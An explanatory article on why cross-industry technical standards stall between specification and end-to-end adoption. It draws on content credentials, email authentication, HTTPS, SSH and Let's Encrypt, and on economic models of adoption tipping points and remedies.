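# Why cross-industry technical standards stall between specification and deployment

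## From a published standard to one that works end to end

A technical standard is a shared set of rules, such as the shape of a plug or the format of an email, that lets products from different makers work together. When several companies agree on a standard, they publish it, and anyone may then build products that follow it. Many standards stall at that point. Some products support them, fewer have the support switched on, and the intended users notice no difference. HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol, was stalled in this way for years, as were the records that help mail services spot forged senders. Content credentials, which are signed records of where a photograph or other file came from, are stalled now. Newer agreements among AI companies face the same difficulty, including those on how software agents should communicate and how developers should handle dangerous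 capabilities.

A photograph from 2025 shows how a standard can work in a camera and in editing software while its results remain hard for readers to see. Rob Pike, a software engineer, photographed a shopping-mall storefront with a Leica M11-P borrowed from the Leica store in Sydney. The M11-P came out in October 2023 and was the first consumer camera to attach content credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). It wrote the camera model, date and exposure settings into the file and signed them. Tim Bray, a software developer and photographer, then cropped and brightened the picture in Adobe Lightroom, which added a signed list of those edits, and published the result on a blog in *C2PA Investigations* (2025). The copy displayed in the article has no record. Clicking on it opens a larger copy that has one, but readers need a browser plug-in to see the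 record. The plug-ins Bray tried showed little, and their "inspect" button led to a broken page. The full history appeared only after Bray dragged the file into Adobe's inspection tool by hand. Bray supports the standard but had trouble finding even this one example made entirely with ordinary commercial products.

### Signatures, certificates and records

The information that disappeared from the small copy is metadata: data about a file, stored inside the file. For a photograph it usually covers who took it, when, and on what terms others may use it. A program can drop the metadata without changing anything a viewer sees. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) lists several places where this happens to news photographs, among them publishers' own systems and the automatic resizing done by content delivery networks, the companies that store copies of a site's files close to its readers. (IPTC,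 the International Press Telecommunications Council, maintains the news industry's standard for photo metadata.)

Ordinary metadata is easy to fake, but a digital signature makes changes detectable. The signer's software first reduces the data to a short string called a hash, which in practice no other data will produce. It then combines the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds, to make the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this private key made the signature and that the hash still fits the data. In a July 2026 crawl of news sites, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) recorded one image whose signature was valid but whose contents no longer matched it. IPTC says the usual cause is a delivery network that recompresses the image.

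A valid signature is evidence of who signed a statement, but the statement can still be false. Leica's record for Pike's photograph gives the wrong date, because Pike had not set the camera's clock. A signature also may not cover the whole file. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that the specification for content credentials provides for detecting tampering with the credentials and certain parts of the file, while an "exclusion range" of other bits can change unnoticed.

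A public key is only a number, so anyone checking a signature needs to know whose key it is. A certificate is a small file that ties a public key to a name, and a certificate authority is an organisation that issues and signs certificates. Browsers and other checking programs carry a trust list of the issuers whose signatures they accept. The relying party is whoever checks a signature, record or claim and acts on the result. When someone opens a page over HTTPS, the browser is the relying party, and it confirms that the site's certificate names the right site and traces back to an authority on its list. A mathematically valid signature can still fail these checks. IPTC's crawler, for example, has a separate category for images whose signer is missing from its list, and according to the category's description, such signers are often legitimate companies.

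Email authentication also uses a public directory, the Domain Name System (DNS), where domain owners publish records about their domains. A domain name is the readable address of a site or mail service, such as example.org. An MX record names the server that receives the domain's mail. An SPF (Sender Policy Framework) record lists the servers that may send mail in the domain's name; `v=spf1 -all` means that none may. Anyone can look up these records, but they protect people only when the receiving mail service checks them and treats forged messages differently as a result.

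### Who writes standards

Most internet standards come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open community of engineers that publishes its work free of charge in a numbered series called RFCs. It produced the rules for email authentication and for the encryption under HTTPS. Companies that share a narrower problem often form a consortium instead, such as the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which writes the specification for content credentials. IPTC (2026) lists Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony among the members of C2PA's steering committee, and counts more than 400 other members. A third source is official standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards institutes and whose documents governments often cite in laws and purchasing rules. The work of these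 groups overlaps. For example, C2PA packages its records in a container format that ISO had already standardised.

Most of these bodies cannot make anyone use what they publish. Thaler (2017), in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, written for the committee that advises the IETF on the internet's architecture, calls timelines "impossible to impose on uncoordinated transitions at the scale of the Internet". Thaler also gives an example of a date that held, the end of analogue television broadcasts in the United States on 12 June 2009, but a regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, set that date. C2PA (2025) describes its aim as "global, opt-in, adoption". A consortium does have the smaller power to decide which products get onto its trust list, and C2PA runs a conformance programme for this purpose. C2PA can therefore turn away a careless camera maker, but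 it cannot oblige a website to keep the record that a careful maker's camera created.

### The stages of adoption

Everything after publication is therefore up to other people, and it helps to have separate words for how far they have got.

| Stage | Meaning | In the case of Pike's photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A published document sets out how conforming products must behave | C2PA publishes the rules for signed records |
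| Implementation | Working code or hardware follows the specification, whether or not anyone has switched it on | Leica and Adobe build signing into a camera and an editor |
| Deployment | The implementation is switched on in real products and services | Pike's camera and Bray's copy of Lightroom both sign the file |
| Enforcement | Someone treats non-compliant traffic, files or companies worse, for example by rejecting or warning about them | Nobody warns readers that the small copy lacks a record |
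| End-to-end adoption | Every party in the chain does its part, so the intended user gets the intended benefit | Readers of the article would see the record without a plug-in or an extra click; they do not |

Unlike the others, enforcement is sometimes unnecessary. If every party gains by taking part, nobody needs to punish those who stay out.

*What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (RFC 5218, Thaler and Aboba, 2008), from the IETF, describes similar stages through three criteria for failure. The first is that no mainstream products implement the protocol. The second is that nobody deploys those products, or that the protocol stays switched off in the ones they do deploy. The third is that no application relies on the protocol, even though it is available and switched on. The first two correspond to implementation and deployment as defined above. The third is closest to a lack of end-to-end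 adoption, but it is much easier to avoid, because one working application is enough. Content credentials meet none of these criteria for failure, since Leica and Adobe ship them, the signing works, and LinkedIn displays them on some posts, but Bray's readers still get the picture without them.

Every newly designed protocol meets all three criteria for failure, because nobody has yet implemented, deployed or used it. Thaler and Aboba therefore advise waiting before judging a protocol, for five to ten years in the average case. C2PA first proposed content credentials in 2021, according to Crouse (2025) in *Cloudflare Adopts Content Credentials for Image Authenticity*, so at the end of 2026 they have only just entered that window and it would be premature to call them a failure. Even ten years may be too short a wait, since HTTPS took about twenty to become the default. Thaler and Aboba also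 call missing implementation, deployment or use "merely a symptom". The causes have more to do with whether a protocol meets a real need and benefits early adopters.

### Why partial adoption multiplies

A signed record that passes through several hands reaches the reader only if none of them drops it. For a news photograph there are at least four steps: the camera signs the picture, the editing software preserves the record and adds to it, the publisher's system keeps it, and the reader's software checks and displays it. Suppose that each step works for half of all pictures, and that success at one step has no bearing on success at the next. Half the pictures survive the first step, a quarter the second, an eighth the third and a sixteenth the fourth:

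0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

If each of the four steps works half the time, about 6% of pictures arrive intact, even though all four industries could truthfully report 50% adoption. At 90% per step, the figure is 66%. For half of all pictures to arrive intact, each step has to work about 84% of the time. Fixing one step completely and leaving the other three at 50% only doubles the result, to 12.5%. When one step almost always fails, improving the others makes little difference. Even if three steps work perfectly, only 1% of pictures arrive intact if the fourth works 1% of the time.

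In practice the steps are rarely independent, which can raise or lower the share of pictures that arrive with their metadata intact. If the same half of pictures gets good treatment at every step, half arrive intact. If the signing cameras belong to photographers whose publishers strip metadata, and the careful publishers buy from photographers with older cameras, possibly none do. The share can never be higher than the share that gets through the weakest step. In one favourable case, Simon reports in *Reuters and Canon Deploy Verifiable Photo Newswire*, a pilot by Reuters, Canon and the Starling Lab preserved all the provenance metadata from end to end. But the partners had planned the whole chain together and needed modified prototype cameras. The pilot is good evidence that the design can work, but rather weak evidence that companies acting separately will get the same result.

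### What adoption figures count

Adoption figures usually describe only one step towards deployment, often an early one. More than 400 organisations belong to C2PA, but membership does not commit a company to deploying the standard. Lists of products that support a standard can also miss later steps. When Cloudflare, a large content delivery network, added support for content credentials in February 2025, its executive Will Allen said that cameras, editing tools and asset managers already had them, but that the "last mile" to the user had been missing.

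IPTC measures much closer to the end of the chain, by fetching the photographs that news sites serve. On 1 November 2026 its crawler analysed 7,350 images from 477 publishers, and IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) reports that 0.54% of them, roughly 40 images, carried content credentials. That was up from 0.22%, or 15 images, in July. Four of those 15 came from IPTC's own website, and the signers were OpenAI, IPTC, Adobe and Canva, none of them a camera maker. With counts this low, a few publishers could change the percentage considerably. The figures also don't show which step failed because, as IPTC acknowledges, it is hard to tell from a crawl at the end of the chain whether an image's credentials were stripped or never existed.

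An adoption figure depends as much on what it is a percentage of as on which stage of deployment it measures. In August 2016, *the encryted web is coming* (2016) found HTTPS on 13.76% of the million most popular websites. It also cites figures from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, showing that HTTPS was approaching half of all page loads. Both figures were right, because traffic concentrates on a few large sites, while a count of sites gives a hobbyist's page the same weight as a search engine. *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (2018) describes the same pattern two years later, when most of the pages people visited used HTTPS because a minority of popular sites did. The gap has since almost closed. For 2025, Web Almanac's *Security* reports HTTPS on 98.8% of requests from mobile devices and 97.3% of home pages. It attributes the remaining difference to the many items that pages load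 from other sites, mostly over HTTPS.

For email, the choice of denominator depends on the question. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found SPF records on 60.2% of all the domains it scanned, but on 79.3% of those with an MX record, meaning those set up to receive mail. The higher figure is a better measure of how many mail operators have published SPF. The lower one may be more useful for assessing exposure to forgery, because a forger can use the name of a domain that handles no mail. About a tenth of the domains without an MX record still publish SPF, and just over half of those use it to forbid all sending.

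Counting messages gives a less encouraging picture than counting domains. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) examined billions of messages sent to organisations up to 2021. Fewer than half of the legitimate messages passed DMARC, a check that builds on SPF, while 10.4% of the phishing messages passed. The SPF survey covered different dates and a different check, so the two results cannot be combined into one rate. Anyone can survey domains by querying a public directory, but counting messages requires the cooperation of a company that handles the mail.

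## Why each party waits for the others

A company that adopts a new standard early pays the whole cost at once, while much of the benefit arrives only when others adopt too. It is therefore often sensible for each company to wait, even if all of them would be better off once everyone had switched. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) presents a simple model of this problem, with the aim of speeding up the spread of security improvements to the internet.

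### Costs, benefits and the tipping point

The model has a set of users, who could be people, companies or websites. A is the set of users who have adopted the standard. Adopting costs user i a fixed amount, c_i, and brings a benefit, b_i(A), that depends on who else is in A. The benefit may grow as others join, but it never shrinks. User i adopts only when the benefit of being in the set exceeds the cost:

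b_i(A) > c_i

Users can see who has already adopted a standard and can switch instantly, so each waits until switching would bring an immediate gain. The standard spreads without outside help only if users can join in an order that lets each one gain on joining. The first user must gain from adopting alone, the second from adopting with one other user, and so on. If nobody gains from going first, adoption doesn't start without outside help.

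A standard benefits society as a whole when its adopters' total benefits exceed their total costs, but some adopters may still lose. Ozment and Schechter call adopters "winners" if their benefit at least covers their cost and "losers" if it does not. Suppose ten companies each gain 3 from a standard and pay 1, while an eleventh gains 1 and pays 5. If all eleven adopt, their combined net gain is 16, but the eleventh loses 4 and so will refuse. The other ten could each pay it 0.4 to cover its loss, but the gains are often spread over so many users that nobody can organise the payment.

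A standard can also stall when there are no losers at all. Suppose that adopting costs everyone 1 and brings everyone 3 once all have adopted. To follow what happens on the way there, Ozment and Schechter assume that the benefit is the same for every adopter and depends only on x, the share of users who have adopted. They borrow a formula from Odlyzko and Tilly in which each new adopter adds a little less than the one before:

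B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), where Q = e^M − 1

Here ln is the natural logarithm and M is the benefit at full adoption. With M = 3, Q is about 19.09. When 1% of users have adopted, the benefit is only 0.17, below the cost of 1. The benefit equals the cost at about 9% adoption, the tipping point above which the next party gains by adopting even without outside pressure. Adoption spreads to everyone once it passes 9%, but below that nobody joins, although universal adoption would leave each user 2 better off.

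### What to do with an unsigned message

Authentication means checking who sent a message and whether anyone changed it on the way. If every honest sender signed their messages, receivers could reject anything unsigned. While some honest senders do not sign, a receiver cannot tell whether an unsigned message is honest or forged. Accepting unsigned messages lets forgeries in and loses the main benefit of authentication, but rejecting them cuts the receiver off from everyone who does not yet sign.

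Ozment and Schechter add this loss to the cost of adopting. They draw it as a curve and give no formula, so the example needs an assumption of its own. Let the cut-off cost be 2(1 − x). It is then 2 when nobody else has adopted, 1 when half have, and zero when everyone has. Adopting now pays only if

ln(1 + 19.09x) > 1 + 2(1 − x)

and the tipping point rises from 9% to about 41%. Halving the cost of adoption itself, from 1 to 0.5, brings it down only to about 30%, because most of the cost at that stage comes from lost contact.

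A better solution is to give receivers a secure way to learn who signs. Once a sender declares that it signs all its messages, receivers can reject unsigned messages in that sender's name and still accept them from everyone else. This avoids cutting off senders that don't sign, so the tipping point returns to 9%. In email, a DMARC record can serve as such a declaration. Ozment and Schechter proposed protecting such declarations with DNSSEC, a standard for signing DNS records, because an attacker could otherwise forge or hide them.

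The percentages depend heavily on the shape of the benefit curve. The last column of the table uses a straight line, 3x, instead of the logarithm. The line has the same maximum and corresponds to Metcalfe's law, in which every new connection is worth as much as the last.

| Illustrative case | Cost of adopting | Tipping point, logarithmic benefit | Tipping point, straight-line benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
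| No cut-off cost | 1 | 9% | 33% |
| Receivers reject all unsigned messages | 1 + 2(1 − x) | 41% | 60% |
| The same, with the adoption cost halved | 0.5 + 2(1 − x) | 30% | 50% |
| Adopters declare themselves securely | 1 | 9% | 33% |

Declarations help more than halving the adoption cost under either curve, but only because the assumed cut-off cost is large. If it were a tenth as large, a subsidy that halved the adoption cost would lower the logarithmic tipping point to about 5% and would be the better choice. A large cut-off cost is realistic for email because, at the pass rates in the phishing study described earlier, a company that rejected every message without a DMARC pass would have lost more than half of its legitimate mail.

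### Six ways past the tipping point

Ozment and Schechter describe six remedies for a stalled standard: a global mandate, a partial mandate, bundling, subnetwork adoption, coordination and subsidy. A mandate requires adoption and penalizes refusal. It can come from a government or from a gatekeeper, a company that handles so much traffic that its rules change what everyone else does.

A global mandate applies to everyone, including those who lose by adopting, and they will resist unless someone covers their costs. In the example with a cut-off cost, the first adopter pays 3 and gains almost nothing, so the penalty for refusing would have to be about 3. Few authorities could impose such a penalty on the whole internet. Ozment and Schechter rule out a global mandate for DNSSEC partly because the US government has no power to deploy it abroad.

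A partial mandate needs to cover only enough users to reach the tipping point, after which the rest join by choice. Governments can impose one on their own agencies and suppliers, and credit card companies imposed one when they required online merchants to use HTTPS. In the example, a mandate covering 15% of users would be enough if the tipping point were 9%, but if it were 41%, adoption would stop at 15%.

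Subsidies lower the cost, through tax breaks for adopters or by paying for software that everyone can use. The history of two early network protocols suggests that free software can matter more than design. IPX was arguably better designed at first than its rival IPv4, but the US defence research agency ARPA had funded an open implementation of IPv4. According to Thaler and Aboba, many others adopted that implementation, and IPv4 became the internet's basic protocol.

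Coordination means a group agrees to adopt together. Somebody has to recruit the members, draft the agreement and perhaps enforce it. The effort is most worthwhile when competitors each fear losing customers if they switch alone and something breaks. Companies had this worry about IPv6, the successor to IPv4. Thaler largely credits the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, with overcoming it by persuading competitors to switch at around the same time, at World IPv6 Launch. In an earlier trial, World IPv6 Day, participants had planned to turn IPv6 off again at the end of the day, but some found no problems and left it on.

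Bundling attaches the standard to something else that early adopters want. Subnetwork adoption relies on a single organisation, or another close group, that is large enough to gain most of the benefit internally. Companies first bought fax machines to connect their own offices, which then gave outsiders a reason to buy one. Internal adoption does not always spread, however. Many organisations use IPsec, a standard for encrypting internet traffic, to connect their staff to the office network. Ozment and Schechter found that this had done little to spread IPsec elsewhere, because a private connection to one employer doesn't benefit anyone outside.

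### How SSH replaced telnet

SSH (Secure Shell) lets someone log in to a distant computer and run commands on it over an encrypted connection. The older program, telnet, sent passwords unencrypted, so an eavesdropper on the network could read them. Tatu Ylönen wrote SSH after an attacker collected passwords this way at his university, and released it in July 1995. It had about 20,000 users by the end of that year and an estimated two million by the end of 2000 (Rosasco and Larochelle, 2003, *How and Why More Secure Technologies Succeed in Legacy Markets*).

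SSH requires matching programs on the user's machine and the server. But most people had accounts on only a few machines, and many on just one, so it made little difference to them how many others had SSH. An administrator could install it across an organisation and get nearly the full benefit almost immediately. Administrators also had a strong reason to do so, because an attacker with one stolen password could often take over a whole machine, and they would have to repair the damage.

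SSH was also easy to switch to because it kept the same general interface as the commands it replaced. It succeeded partly because it bundled in a feature users wanted. It could automatically show a program running on the remote machine in a window on the local one, while users of the older tools had to adjust the settings by hand in each session.

The program handled authentication in a limited but practical way. It remembers which servers have identified themselves with a key and expects the same key next time. The user has to trust the first connection, since an attacker who is present at that moment can pose as the server. Thaler and Aboba note that experts criticised this arrangement but users liked it, and it needed no central service to hand out keys. It suits people who return to the same few machines, but it would protect web users much less because they constantly visit sites they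 have never seen before.

Secure file transfer did far worse than SSH over the same years, although some of its tools came in the same package and used the same encryption. In 2003 most people still moved files with FTP, which sends passwords unencrypted. Rosasco and Larochelle point out that the secure alternatives were often incompatible with one another and offered no attractive new feature. A stolen FTP password also tended to harm only its owner, which gave administrators less reason to act. The comparison is useful because the technology was so similar, but it cannot show which difference mattered most, since all of them favoured SSH.

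### A gain for every party

The case of SSH is one of eight from which Thaler and Aboba drew their advice to protocol designers. They list seven factors that help a new protocol succeed:

- benefits that outweigh the costs;
- incremental deployability, meaning that early adopters gain something even while most others have not adopted;
- freely available code;
- freedom from legal and financial restrictions on use;
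- a specification that anyone can obtain;
- an open process for maintaining it;
- good technical design.

The first two factors on Thaler and Aboba's list matter most. Good design has little effect on early adoption, and they remark that many successful protocols would fail the IETF's own review today. WEP, an early encryption standard for Wi-Fi, had serious security flaws but spread widely because the owner of each wireless network could switch it on without waiting for anyone else and had no alternative. Thaler and Aboba derived their list from the same cases they use to illustrate it, so it is better read as advice from experience than as a tested theory.

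They also count easily overlooked costs, such as retraining staff, disturbing the tools operators already use, and changing how a company charges its customers. These costs may fall on a party that gains little. Thaler therefore recommends that benefits outweigh costs "at *each* entity", which is a stricter test than a positive total. The eleven companies in the earlier example fail it because one of them loses, however much the others gain. Thaler also warns that people analysing incentives can fall into wishful thinking about what other parties will want to do.

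The rule matters most when a standard needs intermediaries, the companies that carry a message between its sender and its intended recipient. They do not appear in Ozment and Schechter's simplified model, where only the share of adopters counts. With multicast, for example, a sender transmits one copy of a video or other stream meant for many people, and the network's routers duplicate it where the paths divide. Between networks, it worked only if every router on the path supported it. Applications received most of the benefit, while network operators had to do the copying and could lose money if they charged senders by the amount of data. According to Thaler and Aboba, the industry mostly chose to send separate copies instead, which uses more bandwidth but needs no change to the routers.

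### Competition, delay and excess inertia

Users in Ozment and Schechter's model look only at who has adopted so far, but companies can also think ahead. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) shows that if firms do so, all have the same preferences and know it, an industry cannot get trapped in an inferior standard. The last firm to decide will switch if all the others have. The firm before it can foresee this and also switches, and the same reasoning applies back to the first firm, which can switch safely.

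When firms are unsure what the others want, each may be willing to follow but afraid to lead. The industry can then stay with the old standard even though its members would be better off with the new one, which economists call excess inertia. Talking to one another may help, which gives a consortium a purpose beyond writing the specification. But a public promise of support commits a firm to little, so it may not reassure a competitor that has to spend money first.

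The second cause of excess inertia is the number of people already using the old standard. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) models a switch that has to be gradual, so early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the losses from temporary incompatibility. The opposite error, excess momentum, is also possible. Newcomers may rush to a new standard and strand existing users, who lose more than the newcomers gain. Slow adoption therefore doesn't prove that something has gone wrong, because the new standard may not be worth switching to.

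Some economists doubt that markets get stuck very often. According to Ozment and Schechter, Liebowitz and Margolis accept that many products become more useful as others adopt them, but argue that property rights, private negotiation or government action can let the people who gain compensate those who pay. Saloner and Shepard later found that larger banks installed cash machines sooner than smaller ones. This fits the idea of subnetwork adoption, since a bank with many branches can offer its own customers a useful network without waiting for its rivals. It does not show that the smaller banks waited too long. Liebowitz and Margolis's objection is more convincing where a few companies can bargain directly than where the benefits are spread over millions of readers or email users.

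An individual company can also benefit from delaying after the tipping point. Ozment and Schechter assume fixed costs and no penalty for adopting late, but they acknowledge that costs may fall as others deploy. In the example without a cut-off cost, the benefit at 15% adoption is 1.35, so a user who adopts now gains 0.35. A user who expects the cost to halve would gain 0.85 by waiting, minus the benefit missed in the meantime. If the cost falls only because others adopt, and they are all waiting too, it may never fall. One answer is to reward early adopters more than late ones, which Thaler describes as part of Bitcoin's strategy.

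The simplified model also leaves out market power, since all its users are alike and none of them profits from keeping the others out. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) models firms that can choose whether their products work together. A customer will pay r + v(y), where r is the product's value on its own and v(y) is the value added by a network that the customer expects to have y users. If products are compatible, y includes every firm's customers; otherwise it includes only those of the firm selling the product. If one firm has 90 customers and a rival has 10, compatibility raises the larger firm's network from 90 to 100 and the rival's from 10 to 100, so the rival gets most of the improvement.

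Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would raise the total welfare of firms and customers. Small firms tend to favour it, sometimes even when it would reduce that total. Firms as a group have less incentive to become compatible than society does, because customers keep part of the gain. Customers will also pay more for a firm's product if they expect the firm to dominate, and this can be enough to make it dominant. These results come from a theoretical model with a single round of sales, so they do not show how often large firms block standards. But they suggest why a dominant company might sit on a standards committee and still be slow to deploy the standard.

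The remedies also change when one company leads. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) distinguishes four routes: separate decisions by each adopter, negotiation in a standards body, following a leader, and using converters or several systems side by side. Ozment and Schechter's basic model covers only the first. Following a leader can avoid a long negotiation, but may give the leader more power over later competition. Converters avoid the need to agree by translating between the old system and the new one. Thaler cautions that a translator in the middle of the path can weaken end-to-end security. Converters are therefore a poor fit for standards built on signatures, which break when the signed data changes.

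### Adoption in name only

In Ozment and Schechter's model, a user either adopts or does not, but a real organisation can adopt the less expensive part of a standard and leave out the rest. In the example with a cut-off cost, when 20% of users have adopted, a user who rejects unsigned messages receives a benefit of 1.57 at a cost of 2.6. An organisation in that position would do better to sign its own messages, perhaps to satisfy a customer, and keep accepting unsigned ones. A survey that looks for signatures would count it as an adopter, but forged messages would still reach its staff.

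The measured value of x can therefore pass the calculated tipping point without triggering further adoption. If 50% of users sign but only a fifth of them reject forgeries, 10% of all users enforce the standard. A partial mandate may widen this gap if it is badly written. If the rule requires only a published record, a company that would lose legitimate mail by rejecting unsigned messages can comply at almost no expense without rejecting any.

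## HTTPS, optional for twenty years and then the default

Credit card companies required HTTPS of the businesses they covered, and for years it spread little further. Netscape, an early browser company, introduced it in 1994, mainly to protect payments and passwords. All the major browsers and web server programs came to support it, so a site could switch it on and use it with its visitors immediately, whatever other sites did. Even so, most page loads were still unencrypted in 2015, though only a few per cent were about five years later.

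### What HTTPS adds to a connection

Plain HTTP sends web pages, and whatever visitors type into them, as readable text. Anyone who controls part of the route can read that text or change it. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) mentions internet providers that inserted advertisements into pages and governments that carried out mass surveillance. HTTPS encrypts the connection with a protocol called TLS (Transport Layer Security), so that nobody along the route can read the messages or alter them unnoticed. It also lets the browser confirm that it has reached the site named in the address.

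Felt, Barnes and colleagues note in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* that, even with HTTPS, an eavesdropper may see the site's name, which the browser sends while setting up the connection, and the length of the encrypted records. A certificate shows only that its holder controls a domain name, which a scammer can do too. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites used HTTPS by 2019. Some observers wanted certificate authorities to do more about such sites. Aas and colleagues, several of whom founded the free certificate authority Let's Encrypt, reply that an authority has no ongoing view of a site's content and can act only by denying service to a whole domain, perhaps because of a bad advertisement on one page.

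### Getting a certificate before 2015

A site operator who wanted HTTPS first had to choose a certificate authority and generate a private key. Next, the operator sent the authority a signing request, proved control of the domain name, paid, and waited, sometimes for days. The operator then installed the certificate on the server, along with the certificates linking it to an authority that browsers trusted. The site's certificate expired after a year or so, and the operator had to repeat most of the work.

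In mid-2015 the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 for a one-year certificate covering a single domain. Prices ran from $69 at GoDaddy to $399 at Symantec, although browsers treated all certificates of this basic type identically. A "wildcard" certificate, which also covers a domain's subdomains, cost $766 on average. One authority, StartCom, had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011 but charged to cancel them. This became a problem in 2014, when the Heartbleed software flaw forced many sites to cancel and replace their certificates.

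Certificates also took work to install and maintain. Aas and colleagues cite usability studies in which administrators often took more than an hour to install a certificate, even when the authority issued it immediately. They also cite a 2013 survey which found that operators had configured only 45% of certificates correctly. About 13% were so badly configured that some visitors could not reach the site. Around 20% of certificates lapsed before anyone renewed them. A lapse could be worse for a small business than never adopting HTTPS, because browsers showed its visitors a warning that they would not have seen on a plain HTTP site.

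Companies that hosted many customers' sites on one machine faced another obstacle. Several sites could share one numerical internet address, so the server needed to know which site's certificate to present. An extension to TLS solved this by having the browser name the site as it connects, but Internet Explorer on Windows XP never supported it. *How to bring HTTPS to the masses?* (Aertsen, 2016) argues that this obstacle had largely disappeared by 2016, since Microsoft had ended support for Windows XP in April 2014 and few people still used it. The computing power needed for encryption was also still a significant expense in 2006, but by 2019 it was negligible for typical sites. Some costs of HTTPS were therefore already falling before anyone offered free certificates to every site.

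### What the card companies' mandate achieved

Visa and Mastercard's rule for online merchants helped make HTTPS common among shops and banks, but Ozment and Schechter found in 2006 that it had not spread far beyond them. There were fewer than 300,000 server certificates, against 40 million registered names in .com alone, or less than one certificate for every 130 names. The comparison is rough, because one certificate can cover several names and many registered names have no website, but the gap is far too large for these factors to explain.

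The merchants' adoption gave other sites little reason to follow. A shop that bought a certificate to satisfy Visa did not make certificates cheaper or easier to install for a blog owner, and it gave the blog's readers no new reason to demand one.

Even the shops' customers were not fully protected. Unless an address began with "https", browsers tried the unencrypted version first and relied on the site to redirect them to the secure one. An attacker on the network could intercept that first request and keep the visitor on an unencrypted connection, and most people could not reliably notice that encryption was missing. Browsers could not refuse unencrypted connections while almost every site still used them, just as mail services could not refuse unsigned messages.

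A 2012 standard, HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), lets a site tell browsers to contact it only over HTTPS. The browser stores the instruction after a successful visit. The first visit remains exposed, so browsers also include a list of sites that have given this instruction. The list had about 106,000 entries in early 2025, according to *The State of https Adoption on the Web* by Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues. That is a tiny fraction of all websites, but it includes many of the most visited ones.

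### From a third of page loads to nearly all

The best-known record of the change comes from Google's Chrome browser. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS accounted for about 30–45% of Chrome's page loads in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020. The figure has hardly changed since then.

Firefox's figures are lower but follow a similar curve. Under 30% of its page loads used HTTPS in 2014. The share doubled between 2016 and 2019, then grew more slowly and passed 80% by the end of 2024. Kerschbaumer and colleagues at Mozilla warn that the method behind these figures undercounts HTTPS. When they measured it more carefully in January 2025, using data from over 140 million users, about 92% of page loads were encrypted.

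Page loads are an imperfect measure because they depend on how people browse. Felt and colleagues give the example of two people who each search on Google, which uses HTTPS, and read the same nine results on HTTP sites. One opens every result in a new tab, so only one page load in ten is encrypted. The other returns to Google after each result, so half are encrypted. Browsing habits can distort a comparison between two groups of users, but they are unlikely to explain a rise that also appears in surveys of websites and in network traffic. At one connection point on a Japanese network, for example, HTTPS grew from around 20% of web traffic in January 2014 to around 40% three years later.

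The countries that started late mostly caught up. In February 2017 the typical Firefox user in the United States loaded 67% of pages over HTTPS, compared with 37% in Japan and 33% in South Korea. Felt and colleagues could not determine whether culture, old technology or law explained the gap. By early 2025, on a slightly different measure, the figures were 96.4% for the United States, 93.8% for Japan and 91.2% for South Korea. Some countries remain far behind, including Myanmar at 55.2% and Sudan at 51.2%.

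### Free certificates without human involvement

Let's Encrypt opened to the public on 3 December 2015. It grew out of two projects that merged in 2013, one at Mozilla and the other run by the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. A non-profit runs it with money from sponsors, some of which used to pay for certificates themselves. Of the six remedies for a stalled standard, it is a subsidy, but a fairly cheap one, with a budget of $2.9 million for 2017 and 13 full-time employees in May 2019.

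Let's Encrypt can run on so little because it automates nearly all the work with a protocol called ACME (Automatic Certificate Management Environment). A program on the site's server requests a certificate for a name such as example.org. Let's Encrypt replies with a challenge that only someone in control of that name should be able to complete, such as placing a specified file on the site or adding a specified record to its DNS. Once the program has done this, Let's Encrypt checks the result over the network and issues the certificate. The program can then install the certificate and repeat the process before the certificate expires. The IETF published ACME as a standard in 2019, so other authorities and software makers can use it too.

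Aas and colleagues argue that Let's Encrypt's zero price and its automation depended on each other. An authority that gives away millions of certificates cannot afford to have staff check each one, and requiring payment would make it harder for software to obtain certificates without human help. Let's Encrypt also limited its certificates to 90 days, partly to encourage automatic renewal, since few people would want to renew by hand every quarter. In 2019, only 2.9% of its renewals came after the old certificate had expired.

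A new authority also has to get onto browsers' trust lists. Let's Encrypt avoided a long wait by getting IdenTrust, an established authority, to vouch for it, so that browsers that trusted IdenTrust would also accept Let's Encrypt's certificates. By January 2019, Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates covering 223 million domain names and had more certificates in use than all other authorities combined.

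### Hosting companies that switched it on for everyone

Most people who have a website do not run a server, so their hosting company had to install even a free, automatic certificate for them. Aertsen examined the first year of Let's Encrypt by matching the domain names in its public certificate logs to the organisations that hosted them. By September 2016, hosting companies accounted for 68% of the domains with a certificate. Three companies accounted for 47%: Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, the French host OVH, and the online shop platform Shopify. All three had announced that they would obtain certificates for their customers.

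In April 2016, WordPress.com announced that it was turning on HTTPS for the blogs it hosted. The company made the decision for all its bloggers, so they did not have to understand certificates, compare prices or decide whether their readers needed encryption. Its cost barely depended on the number of blogs. Hosts could previously sell HTTPS as an extra with their more expensive packages, and some continued to do so.

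*HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* gives evidence that the hosts' choices mattered. The researchers scanned a million popular sites in August 2017, then opened accounts with eight hosting providers to see what an ordinary customer would experience. Cloudflare turned on HTTPS automatically for free, and 80.6% of the less popular sites on Cloudflare supported it. GoDaddy left HTTPS out of its cheapest package and charged extra for it on other packages, and 23.8% of the less popular sites it hosted supported HTTPS. Among less popular sites that organisations hosted themselves, the figure was 25.4%.

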